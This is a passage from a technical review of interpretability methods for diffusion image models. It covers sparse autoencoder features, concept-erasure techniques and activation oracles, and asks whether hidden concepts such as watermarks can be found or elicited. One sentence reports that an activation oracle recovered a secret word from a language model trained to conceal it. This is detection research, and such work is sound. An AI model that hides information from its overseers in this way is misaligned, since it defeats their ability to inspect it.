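A positive $A_{ij}$ strengthens the feature at that position, and a negative one weakens it. Setting $A_{ij} = -S^\rho_{ij}$ subtracts exactly the feature's contribution as measured by the SAE, though Surkov and colleagues often subtracted six times as much to make the effect easy to see.

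Classifier-free guidance complicates this because the network runs both with and without the prompt, and guidance amplifies the difference between the two outputs. Suppose the feature shifts the network's output by $\delta$. Adding it in both runs leaves that difference unchanged, so the final output shifts by only $\delta$. Adding it only in the prompted run gives a shift of $(1+w)\delta$, or $7.5\delta$ when $w = 6.5$. Also subtracting it in the unprompted run gives $(1+2w)\delta$, or $14\delta$. This rough calculation fits what Surkov and colleagues found in the full SDXL model, where a tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when added to both runs and worked best with opposite signs.

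### Features for things the prompt didn't mention

One test prompt asks for a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In the block that seems to govern composition, turning down one of the most active features removed strings of lights from the background. Turning down another removed umbrellas and tents, and turning down a third removed people. The prompt mentions none of these, so the dictionary contains features for implicit concepts.

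Some features in the bottleneck represent things few people would think to request, such as the lower right part of a face or the left edge of the main object. These features come closest to concepts that have no established word, but changing them had only subtle effects.

Surkov and colleagues also turned features on with an empty prompt. They replaced the block's entire update with a single feature, at a strength based on its usual activation. Features from the composition block often produced related objects, while those from a later block, which mostly controls style, produced textures. A feature can therefore elicit a concept without a text prompt. But the researchers found these features in images generated from prompts, and a prompt can presumably produce strings of lights too.

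For a larger test, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig with big eyes. The model drew both from the same starting noise, and a separate program marked the animal in each picture. The researchers then took the features that differed most between the two animals and transferred them from the pig to the bunny. Across 296 examples of nine kinds of edit, SAE features gave a better trade-off than neurons between matching the new description and preserving the original picture. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture.

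SAE features also beat a simple alternative that moves the whole difference in activations without an SAE. That alternative still worked well, and the SAE edit approaches it as it moves more features. The SAE's main advantage here is finer control. This test depends on naming the concept, because the researchers rank features by comparing two prompts.

### When a feature can still change the picture

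SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, which hides the order in which concepts form. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They generated images from 200,000 captions and trained separate SAEs on activations from the first, middle and last steps, in three blocks around the bottleneck. Each SAE has 5,120 features and uses 10 or 20 of them at each position.

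The layout of the picture is partly settled before any objects are visible. The researchers used the features from the first step to predict where each object in the prompt would end up. They scored each prediction by dividing the area that the predicted and actual regions share by the total area they cover. The average score at the bottleneck was about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the finished image contained no recognisable objects yet. By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as good as they would get.

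Tinaz and colleagues tested control over layout by trying to confine ten kinds of object, such as dogs and books, to a chosen quarter of the picture. To test control over style, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings on 1,000 prompts.

| Part of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit counted as a success | Average change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
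| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object placed at random would land in the right quarter 25% of the time, so only the early edits clearly worked. The style figures overstate success, because an edit counts as successful if the picture's similarity to the style's description rises at all, which random changes might achieve about half the time. Edits in the middle steps still had the largest effect, raising similarity about three times as much on average as edits in the other two stages.

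A watermark has no obvious place in this sequence, because its position is a matter of layout but its thin, pale lettering is more like texture. A search for watermark features should therefore cover several steps. Each step has its own dictionary, so researchers have to look for the matching feature in each one.

Tinaz and colleagues also found features that activate only at particular corners or edges, whatever the picture shows. They suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features. Watermarks often sit in corners, so a real watermark feature could easily be mistaken for one of these artefacts. Comparing the feature's activation on watermarked and clean pictures would help tell them apart.

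### Looking up a feature by its pictures

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of dictionaries. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on two diffusion transformers that generate images in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs cover five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the activations.

D-Scope represents each feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image. It passes these patches through SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The weighted average of their positions in that space, $v_i$, summarises what feature $i$ responds to. A user then types a request, such as "red dress", and the method picks the feature whose average is closest to the request. This can return a feature for dresses in general, so a second version first subtracts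 the position of "dress" from that of "red dress".

The chosen direction, scaled to length one and written $\hat u$, goes into the activations $h$ at each position $p$ of the target object:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

$M_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $R(t)$ is the typical size of an activation at step $t$. A strength $\rho$ of 0.15 therefore shifts the activation by 15% of its typical size.

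Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts, such as colours, materials and patterns, in ten contexts each, giving 1,000 cases. They compared the single feature with two alternatives that use more information. One is the full difference between the activations for the original prompt and for a prompt that describes the desired result. The other uses that second prompt itself. The scores below are average gains in similarity to the request, multiplied by 1,000. SANA is the slower model that SANA-Sprint was trained to imitate.

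| Model | Best dictionary, one feature per request | Full activation difference | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SANA | 30.0 | 34.8 | 39.3 |

Prompts did better than single features on all three models, even though the comparison favoured the features in two ways. For each case, the researchers reported the feature strength that gave the highest score, and they used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result. However, the features changed the rest of the image less. On SANA-Sprint, they changed it less than half as much as the target prompt did.

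The models draw these concepts well on request, so it's unsurprising that prompting does better on average. There could still be some cases among the 1,000 where the prompt fails and the feature works. Each case has both kinds of image, so this would be worth checking.

The search starts with a typed request, so it can't return a concept that nobody has thought of. But the patches don't depend on the request, so someone could skip the last stage and browse the patches for anything unexpected.

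### Differences between images from the same prompt

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between pictures generated from the same prompt, without using a list of concepts or contrasting prompts. "A picture of a cat" may produce a kitten or an old cat, indoors or outdoors, and these differences show what the prompt doesn't specify.

ELROND takes two images, $i$ and $j$, that the model drew from the same prompt embedding $c$. It adds noise to the first and asks the network for its estimate of the clean image, $f_t(c, z_t^{(i)})$. It then measures how far this estimate is from the second image and calculates how the embedding would have to change to bring it closer:

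$$L=\big\|f_t(c,z_t^{(i)})-z_0^{(j)}\big\|^2,\qquad g=\nabla_c L=2J^\top\big(f_t(c,z_t^{(i)})-z_0^{(j)}\big)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the estimate responds to small changes in the embedding. The researchers collected 10,000 such gradients $g$ for each subject, using only the part of the embedding for the subject's word. They then looked for recurring directions with either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. To use a direction $d$, they scale it by $\lambda$ and add it to the word's embedding: $e' = e + \lambda d$.

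They first tried this on a small model that draws squares, triangles and circles, where they had chosen which properties vary. ELROND found the right number of directions for the square (three varying colour values) and the triangle (the same plus size), and these overlapped with the true ones by about 95%. For the circle it found eight instead of six. The two extra directions changed the image six to nine times as much as random ones, so Skierś and colleagues conclude that the model responds to inputs that correspond to none of the properties in the data. A simpler explanation may be that the extra two directions turn a circle into a square or a triangle, since they had removed only the six properties that vary among circles.

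On a distilled version of SDXL, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions changed images about three times as much as random directions of equal length. A vision-language model classified the main change as one to the subject, rather than the background or style, in 97.7% of image pairs with SAE directions.

The distilled model draws a much narrower range of pictures than the original SDXL. Adding random combinations of three ELROND directions restored much of that range. Measured by FID, where lower is better, the distance from the original model's pictures fell from 50.3 to 25.1 for dogs and from 86.9 to 38.9 for people, but only from 104.0 to 99.6 for monsters. These directions came from the distilled model itself, so it could already draw pictures that it seldom drew from the plain prompt. A prompt that names a breed of dog might produce such pictures equally well.

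The formula also shows what ELROND can't find. Suppose two pictures differ in colour and in whether they have a watermark, and the embedding can only influence colour. If the estimate differs from the second picture by 0.2 in colour and 1 in watermark, then

$$J^\top\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1\end{pmatrix}=0.2$$

and the watermark leaves no trace in the gradient. In the experiments by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, a property that no caption mentioned seemed to be in this position, or close to it. If watermarks are too, ELROND will miss them.

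It's still worth trying. If 11% of a prompt's images carry a watermark, about one random pair in five will have a watermark on only one image, so 10,000 gradients would include roughly 2,000 relevant comparisons. The gradients should cover the whole prompt, since a watermark isn't tied to a particular word such as "cat". If one of the resulting directions produced watermarks, it would show that the prompt embedding can control them, though perhaps only with embeddings that no real text produces.

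### How names come back in when the aim is removal

Anyone who wants to remove a concept has to find its features in the dictionary. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, do this with a score. Let $\mu(i,t,D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ over a set of images $D$. With $D_c$ for images that contain the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ for images that don't, the score is

$$\text{score}(i,t,c)=\frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

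The score here leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that accounts for 30% of all activation in pictures of bears and 5% in other pictures scores 0.25. Dividing by the totals keeps features that are active everywhere from dominating the ranking.

During generation, SAeUron changes the selected features wherever they are more active than their average over all the images:

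$$f_i \;\to\; \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,f_i,\qquad \gamma_c<0$$

The multiplier is negative, so the method pushes the activation away from the concept and doesn't merely set the feature to zero.

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained to draw 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. After they removed a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of the images generated from prompts naming it, but still recognised other styles 98.7% of the time and objects 98.1% of the time. Removing objects was harder, with corresponding figures of 84.2% for the removed object, 90.1% for other objects and 76.8% for styles. SAeUron's average over the three measures ranked first of ten methods for removing styles and second for removing objects.

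One of their checks is more relevant to concepts that prompts don't control. When they read the SAE features only from the run without a prompt, a simple classifier could still tell which object the picture showed, and it became more accurate as the noise cleared. About two features per object, on average, were enough for high accuracy at most steps. The features can therefore reflect what is in the picture even when the network isn't given the word for it, as a feature for a watermark would have to.

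The method still uses concept names at two points. One is the score, which needs two sets of images that Cywiński and Deja sort by prompt. But the formula works just as well if a watermark detector sorts them. All the images could then come from the same captions, as in the neuron search proposed earlier, and no prompt would need to name the concept.

SAeUron's SAEs were trained on 81,600 prompts that cover each of the 20 objects with and without each of the 50 styles, so they could learn the same concepts that SAeUron later had to remove. SAeUron worked less well on concepts missing from that data.

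*Concept Acupuncturist* avoids this second problem by using the general-purpose dictionaries from SDXL Turbo. Xiahou and colleagues score the features in all four blocks with nearly the same formula, choose the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keep every feature there that scores at least a fifth as high. They turn these features down, record the block's resulting output, and retrain the block to produce that output directly, so the finished model no longer needs the SAE. In tests on four concepts with one-step generation, the method removed the target concept an average of 36 percentage points more often than the best rival. Choosing the features still requires examples sorted by whether they contain a named concept.

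Turning down one feature was enough to remove nudity. For churches, Xiahou and colleagues tried each of the five most active features separately, and none removed the church completely.

A dictionary may spread "church" over features for spires, arched windows and stone walls, with no single feature for the whole. Researchers call this feature splitting. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) prevents it by adding labels. After ordinary training, the method assigns each concept to the feature with the highest SAeUron score. It then continues training with an extra loss of $-\log\sigma(v)$ whenever the concept is present, where $v$ is that feature's activation before the sparsity rule and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss is large when the feature is weak, so training gathers the concept in that feature. The paper reports a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron at removing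 objects.

The labels come from the prompts, which works for bears because a prompt that asks for a bear usually produces one. For an implicit concept, the labels would be wrong because an image with an unrequested watermark, for example, would be labeled as having none. The loss would then never strengthen a watermark feature. Here too, labels from a detector could replace those from the prompts.

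### Why the text encoder is the wrong place to look

Some researchers train the SAE on the text encoder instead of the denoising network. In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) do this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 30,000 prompts and a dictionary of 3,072 features, which they call neurons. To find the feature for nudity, they have a language model write 100 pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They keep only the features that are active in the first kind of prompt and never in the second, and rank them by how often and how strongly they activate.

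Subtracting the top feature from the text encoder's activations cut the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 646 to 25, and subtracting the top 20 cut it to 17. The SAE's training data included prompts from the collection used in this test, so the reduction might be smaller on other prompts. Even so, one direction in the text encoder clearly has a large influence on nudity.

An SAE trained on the text encoder's activations can't isolate a watermark that the prompt didn't ask for. The text encoder receives only the prompt, not the starting noise. If the same caption gives a watermark with one seed and a clean picture with another, the encoder's activations are identical in both cases, and so are any SAE features computed from them. Those features can't distinguish the two pictures, because the difference arises later, in the denoising network.

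He and colleagues consider this independence from noise an advantage, which is reasonable for a concept that depends mostly on the prompt's wording. A text-encoder SAE might also find wording that tends to go with watermarks. For example, turning down a feature for news photos might make Getty's watermark appear less often.

Turning a feature up adds a direction to the text encoder's activations, which can create prompt embeddings that no text produces. One of those embeddings might elicit a watermark, but a dictionary trained only on prompts doesn't show which direction to try.

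### What a dictionary can miss

Every SAE described here that reads a denoising network was trained on activations from pictures the network generated from prompts. If a concept never appears in those pictures, the SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for it. This is a serious problem for concepts that only an internal change brings out, such as the women with hats in Park and colleagues' experiment, but less so for implicit concepts, which do appear in the pictures. One might fix this by adding noise to real photographs, running the network on them, and training the SAE on the resulting activations. Any concept in the photographs could then affect the activations, even if the network never generates it.

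SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Those that Tinaz and colleagues trained accounted for between 36% and 78% of the variance, and a concept could be in the rest. Faint concepts are especially likely to be lost. An SAE limited to 20 features at each position may use them for a tree's leaves, branches and light and omit a pale watermark over the tree, because the omission adds little to the error. Edits usually add or subtract the feature's direction in the original activation, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, but this doesn't help find a concept for which the SAE has no feature.

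Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary either. One of the SAEs in *D-Scope* explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, or about 280 of 18,432. Only 0.5% of the features that Xu and colleagues sampled from it were active in the 64 different images that their method requires. Starting the SAE from the average activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use in every comparison. The 64-image rule also makes rare concepts harder to find. A feature that responds only to something in one picture out of 10,000 would need about 640,000 pictures to qualify.

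The features an SAE learns may also depend on chance. Xu and colleagues cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features when training starts from different random numbers. *D-Scope* used one random start for each of its 150 configurations, so its results don't show how much this matters for image models. If a watermark feature appeared in one dictionary but not in the next, that would be stronger evidence about the SAE than about the image model. Skierś and colleagues repeated ELROND's analysis on fresh sets of images, and the directions overlapped by 93%, but this result is for principal component analysis, which is more stable by design than an SAE.

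### The missing experiment

None of the studies covered here shows a feature that, when turned up, produces a concept that prompts fail to elicit, though most of them weren't designed to look for one.

| Study | What the researchers turned up | Comparison with prompts for the same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | Single features, and groups of features moved between images | Only prompts that had worked |
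| Tinaz and colleagues | Features for objects and styles | None |
| Xu and colleagues | One feature per request | Prompts did better on average |
| Skierś and colleagues | Directions in the prompt embedding | Only the plain prompt, such as "a picture of a dog" |

For their test, Surkov and colleagues checked every pair of images by eye and kept only those that showed what the prompts asked for. This makes sense for a test of editing, but it excludes the relevant cases, where the prompt failed to produce the concept. The removal studies mostly turn features down and choose concepts that prompts elicit easily, since otherwise there would be nothing to remove.

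The experiment appears to need little computation. The four SDXL Turbo dictionaries contain 20,480 features in total. Xiahou and colleagues measured about 0.68 seconds per image for this model, so generating five images with each feature turned up would take less than a day on one graphics processor. People or a vision-language model could then pick out features that reliably add something recognisable to images from neutral prompts.

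For each of these, the researchers would try to get the same result with prompts, including the concept's name, indirect phrases like "news photo" and the results of an automated search. They would generate at least 100 new images with the best prompt and 100 with the feature, and count how many show the concept without knowing which method made each image. As in the neuron searches, they would need a random control, here random directions of the same length, and a second test on new images for any feature that seems to beat the prompts.

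If activating an SAE feature produced a concept that prompts cannot elicit, the result would avoid the main objection to fitted vectors, because the SAE learns only from the model's own activity. A failure would be less informative. Xu and colleagues point to research on language models in which the features that respond to a concept were not always the ones that produce it, and a concept split across several features might require activating them together.

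For watermarks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a better choice than SDXL Turbo because later versions produce far fewer. If 11% of its images carry a watermark, as a detector suggested for version 1.5, the 200,000 captions Tinaz and colleagues used would have produced about 22,000 watermarked images for training their SAEs. A detector could sort new images from the same captions by whether they have a watermark, and SAeUron's score would narrow the 5,120 features in each dictionary to a short list. The researchers would then turn those features up on captions that rarely produce a watermark and compare the results with images from the same captions plus the word "watermark".

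## Putting what is found into words

A search through features yields a dictionary entry and a set of pictures that activate it. Someone then has to describe the feature before other people can judge what it is. A good description lets people recognise the concept in new pictures, but it may not work as a prompt. For example, "watermark" is an accurate description, yet adding the word to prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't make watermarks more likely.

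The words can also be wrong in a way that's hard to notice. If prompts can't elicit a concept because captions contained no word for it, a method that learned its words from captions may return the word for the closest concept instead.

### Rewriting a concept as a mix of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, introduced Conceptor, which rebuilds a concept in Stable Diffusion from other words. Each of the text encoder's roughly 50,000 tokens has a fixed vector $w_i$, and Conceptor looks for a weighted mix of them:

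$$w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

The image model first generates 100 pictures from a prompt for the concept, such as "a painter". A small network then assigns a weight to every token, and is trained so that the image model can denoise those pictures well when the weighted mix of tokens replaces the concept's name. An extra term in the loss encourages the network to put most of the weight on a few tokens, and the description includes only the 50 tokens with the highest weights.

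Conceptor explains a single picture by removing tokens one at a time and redrawing the picture from the same starting noise. If the picture hardly changes, the token stays out. Often only two or three remain. Conceptor broke a snake down into "twisted" and "gecko", and a camel's texture and colour came from "cashmere". A picture of a painter depended on "Monet", which wasn't in the prompt, and removing that token made the painting in the picture disappear. Weakening "Trump" in a picture of a president left a man who looked like Obama.

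These concepts are implicit, but a user can still type a word like "Monet" into a prompt. Individual words in the longer lists also call for some caution, because only 63–70% of the top 25 tokens stayed the same when Chefer and colleagues repeated the analysis with different pictures and random starts.

The mixes reproduce the original pictures well. Across 188 concepts, their FID (lower is better) was 9.8, compared with 18.2 for the best alternative. Two sets of pictures generated from the same prompts scored 7.1 against each other.

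Conceptor can output only vocabulary tokens. Suppose there were only two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concept needed (1, -0.5). Weights can't be negative, so the best mix is the first word alone, and the resulting list doesn't show that anything is missing. A vocabulary of 50,000 is far less restrictive, but the mix still has to pass through the text encoder. If the denoising network never learned to control the concept through text, as seemed to happen when Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed a property from every caption, no mix of words will produce it.

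The list can't be used as a prompt either, because nobody can type the weights. In the weighted mix for "bridge", the token "link" adds a solid connection between the two sides, but when used alone as a prompt, it produces Link, the video game character.

To try Conceptor on watermarks, researchers could fit its mix of words to watermarked pictures instead of pictures generated from a prompt. They would get 50 words even if the mix didn't produce watermarks, so they would have to generate images from it and count how many have watermarks.

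### Starting the search from a name

Conceptor turns pictures into words. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, instead starts with a name and looks for the SAE features that match it, using Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries for SDXL Turbo.

ESSI puts the name into 25 prompts, such as "a bear in the jungle", and generates one image from each. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a text describes, outlines the bear in every image. ESSI ranks features with SAeUron's score, computed only inside the outlines, which keeps the background out of the comparison. A simple classifier then uses only the top few features to distinguish positions inside the outline from those outside it. ESSI keeps the smallest number of features, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that uses all of them. If the classifier using all features is 90% accurate, the target is 85.5%.

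This takes about 28 trillion calculations per concept. SAeUron takes 250 quadrillion, about 9,000 times as many, because it generates many images to tune its settings. Baker tested both on 20 common objects. With removal strengths set automatically, ESSI removed the object from 67.6% of images and SAeUron from 72.2%. After a search for the best strength, ESSI reached 82.7% and SAeUron 93.7%. The search adds another 31 quadrillion calculations for ESSI, so its better result takes about an eighth of the computation SAeUron's does. Both methods left other objects recognisable at least 97% of the time.

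Baker also used the same features to add objects to pictures. The score is the change in a classifier's rating for the added object, divided by the average change for the other objects. ESSI had the highest score, 2.64, but only when it reused the strength from the compute-intensive search. The score doesn't distinguish increases in the ratings from decreases, or measure how often the object appeared.

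For the concept "people", the features found with ESSI removed almost nothing, while those found with SAeUron in the same dictionary worked fairly well. A dictionary may therefore have a feature for a concept even when a search fails to find it.

Like *D-Scope*'s search, ESSI can only find concepts that someone thought to name. The name must also work as a prompt, because an image in which SAM 3 finds no match provides no positive examples. For "watermark" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the 25 images would probably provide none.

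As with SAeUron, using images from ordinary captions and detecting the concept with SAM 3 would avoid this problem. The name would then only have to let SAM 3 recognize the concept, not make the diffusion model draw it. But comparing the inside and outside of an outlined area suits objects better than properties of the whole picture, such as uneven light, which has no clear outline.

### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

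A language model can describe activations without a list of concepts to choose from. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, and used one to recover a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) extended the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO).

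The activations come from 500,000 images, each generated in 28 steps, and were recorded at steps 6, 13 and 21. They form a 32 × 32 grid, which a small network condenses into 64 vectors. These vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of a question to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The system learns to answer questions about the finished image from about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. Each of the three steps has its own DAO.

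The researchers separate two kinds of question. *PromptQA* questions are about things the prompt specified, such as what a person is repairing when the prompt mentions a bicycle. *ImplicitQA* questions are about details the prompt did not specify. For the prompt "capital letter a", one such question is what colour the letter is, and the answer is dark green.

They tested the DAO on 1,000 new images, with 3,000 questions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of answers at step 6 that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged correct.

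| Source of the answer | PromptQA | ImplicitQA |
|---|---|---|
| DAO without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| DAO with activations from other images | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model shown the unfinished image | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| DAO | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The DAO also did best at steps 13 and 21. Its accuracy on PromptQA stayed roughly level, while accuracy on ImplicitQA tended to rise as the image took shape. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, but answers about texture, clothing and colour improved a lot. This fits the order that Tinaz and colleagues found with SAEs.

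More than a third of the ImplicitQA answers were right without any activations, so the activations account for about 31 percentage points of the 66.6% accuracy. The comparison with the vision-language model is harder to interpret because Yamamoto and colleagues trained the DAO on millions of questions about unfinished images but used the other model without further training. With similar training, the vision-language model might extract much more information from the same blurred picture.

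PromptQA also shows how much the DAO misses. A language model given only the prompt answered 80–90% of those questions correctly. The DAO answered 55.3% correctly, although the image network had received the same prompt. So if a DAO doesn't mention a watermark, that is only weak evidence that the activations contain no trace of one.

### Is the answer really in the activations?

A fluent description may not come from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in language models in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). On questions such as which currency a country uses, a method that read Llama's activations averaged 64% accuracy, the same as Llama scored when given only the original text and the question. In other tests, the describing model often filled in facts from its own knowledge.

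PromptQA has this weakness because the prompt alone is enough to answer its questions. ImplicitQA is a better test, and the DAO's answers on it beat those of a language model given the prompt and even a vision-language model given both the prompt and the unfinished image.

Each prompt produced a single image, so the DAO may only have learned what Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually draws for a given kind of prompt. If the model nearly always makes a plain letter "a" dark green, the DAO could infer the prompt from the activations and answer with that colour. To rule this out, researchers could generate several images from each prompt and keep only questions whose answers differ between those images. If the DAO still answered correctly, it would have to be using information about the particular image.

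Even then, reading the colour of the letter early doesn't show that no prompt could have set it. "A dark green capital letter a" would probably have worked. ImplicitQA selects details that the given prompt left open, most of which are easy to request.

The answers also depend on which words the DAO learned. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can take images as input, wrote the training questions and answers from the prompts and finished pictures. If Luna never mentioned a property, the DAO has no example answer for it and is likely to describe it as something more familiar. The DAO's vocabulary is still much richer than Conceptor's list of single tokens.

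### Steering and locating by description

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the DAO to change images. They add an adapter to the image model and train it so that the DAO comes to prefer a chosen answer. For the question "What medium is the image made in?", the desired answer might be "Pencil" and the undesired one "Photography". If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the DAO gives these answers, the loss for the question is

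$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\ell^+-\ell^-)}\big)$$

With $\ell^+=-1$ and $\ell^-=-3$, the loss is about 0.13. Swapping the two values raises it to about 2.13. Training lowers the loss by changing the image model's activations, while a second term discourages changes to the rest of the picture.

One test compared the DAO's adapters with those from Concept Sliders, an earlier method that trains an adapter from two contrasting phrases, such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The test covered eight attributes, mostly styles and lighting, and limited how much the picture could change on average. At the tightest limit, the DAO's adapters produced the attribute in 40.6% of images and Concept Sliders in 16.8%. At the loosest limit, the figures were 81.2% and 75.8%.

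The large gap at the tightest limit may partly reflect which strengths the researchers tried. They tested six for the DAO and four for Concept Sliders. For pencil sketches, no tested strength of Concept Sliders both stayed within the limit and raised the success rate, so the method scored zero. A strength between zero and the lowest one tested might have done better.

More importantly for hidden concepts, Yamamoto and colleagues didn't compare steering with adding "as a pencil sketch" to the prompt, which would probably succeed for most of these attributes. Still, steering doesn't require the word to work as a prompt, because the description goes to the DAO and not to the image model's text encoder. Training an adapter with the question "Is there a watermark?" and the desired answer "Yes" might work even if "watermark" fails as a prompt, provided that the DAO has learned to recognise watermarks.

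The DAO can also help locate the parts of the network that influence a named attribute. The researchers generate two images from the same noise with prompts that differ only in that attribute, such as "red door" and "blue door". For each component $c$ (an attention head, for example), they estimate how much it moves the DAO's preference from "blue" to "red":

$$\text{score}(c)=\big(o_c^{\text{red}}-o_c^{\text{blue}}\big)\cdot \bar g_c$$

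Here $o_c$ is the component's output, and $\bar g_c$ is the average rate at which the DAO's preference changes with that output. A component scores high if its output differs between the two images in a direction that affects the DAO's preference.

To check the ranking, they replaced the outputs of the top-ranked components in one image with those from the other. Across five attributes, swapping the top 4 of 1,375 components changed the attribute in 56.2% of images, compared with 7.5% for 4 random components. Swapping the top 32 changed it in 86.3%, compared with 12.5% for 32 random ones.

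Some of the top components, especially in the first block, scored high for every attribute, so a high rank doesn't mean a component is specific to one concept. In a separate test, the researchers trained adapters on only eight components at a time. Adapters on the components ranked highest for the target attribute produced it in 34.4% of images, compared with 16.9% for another attribute's top components and 8.1% for random ones.

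This search can't begin with a concept that prompts fail to control, because it uses only pairs of prompts for which the DAO gives different answers. For "a kitten" and "a kitten, watermark", the answers would usually be the same. They would differ for two images generated from the same prompt, one with a watermark and one without, but those images would also differ in many other ways.

### Turning the description back into a prompt

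The best way to find out whether words were the problem is to prompt the image model with the description and measure how reachable the concept is.

Researchers who label neurons in image classifiers already do something similar. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from a neuron's description and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. Each generated image is paired with each photograph, and the score is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. For neurons with a known meaning in one classifier, correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47. *LINE* (2026) still uses this test. The test works only if the image generator can draw what the description names. If the generator can't draw watermarks when prompted, the correct label "watermark" will score about as badly as a random one.

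A study of hidden concepts needs to measure that failure, so it has to check separately that the description is accurate. Work on language models shows why. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new word vectors to produce particular behaviours, asked the model what each new word meant, and then replaced the word in the prompt with that description. The learned words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, while longer descriptions closed 83%.

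For one behaviour, using the word "like" very often, the learned word closed 103% of the gap, while its description closed only 32%. A plain request to use "like" in every sentence would surely do better than that description, so the failure of one description is little evidence that other prompts would fail.

Conversely, a prompt can work without describing its effect in a way people understand. Asking for "a lack answer" cut one model's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though few people would read "lack" as a request for brevity.

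For an image model, the full check could build on the feature experiment proposed earlier:

1. Start with a feature that reliably adds something recognisable to images from neutral prompts.
2. Collect several descriptions of what the feature adds from people, a vision-language model and a system like the DAO.
3. Show each description to people who haven't seen the feature, and ask them to pick out the images in which it was turned up.
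4. Add each description to the neutral prompts, choose the one that works best, and count how often the concept appears in a new set of images.

An overall similarity score can't replace the count, because a faint watermark would barely change it. *PROVE* (2026), which recovers prompts from pictures, uses this kind of overall comparison between the regenerated image and the original.

Reachability then shows how much of the feature's effect the words recover:

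$$\frac{R_{\text{description}}-R_{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{feature}}-R_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the concept appears in 2% of ordinary images, 70% of images generated with the feature activated, and 19% of images prompted with the description. The feature then raises the rate by 68 percentage points and the description by 17, a quarter as much. A prompt can therefore elicit the concept, but much less reliably than activating the feature inside the model.

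| | People can use the description to pick out the images | They can't |
|---|---|---|
| It works as a prompt | The concept only lacked the right words | The prompt works indirectly |
| It fails as a prompt | The concept may be unreachable by prompt | The description may simply be wrong |

"Watermark" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 belongs in the bottom left because people understand it but it doesn't elicit the concept. "News photo" belongs in the top right for the closely related versions that Getty's side tested, because it produced watermarks without describing them. When an accurate description fails, that is therefore a reason to search more widely for prompts, starting with the captions of the images that activate the feature most. These may contain indirect prompts that nobody would think of when describing the concept.

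## Comparing internal edits with removal by prompt

Most methods for removing a concept from an image model start from its name. They work best on concepts the model readily draws when prompted, such as churches and parachutes. When the name doesn't evoke the concept, as with "watermark" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gives these methods little information about what to remove, and editing neurons or features might work better. None of the neuron and feature studies described so far tried to remove watermarks, so the evidence for internal edits is indirect.

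### What each method does with the name

*VisualErase* (2026) notes that many removal methods redirect what the model generates when the prompt relates to the target concept. These methods differ mainly in where they make the change.

A negative prompt leaves the model alone and changes only the guidance. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, write the combined noise estimate as

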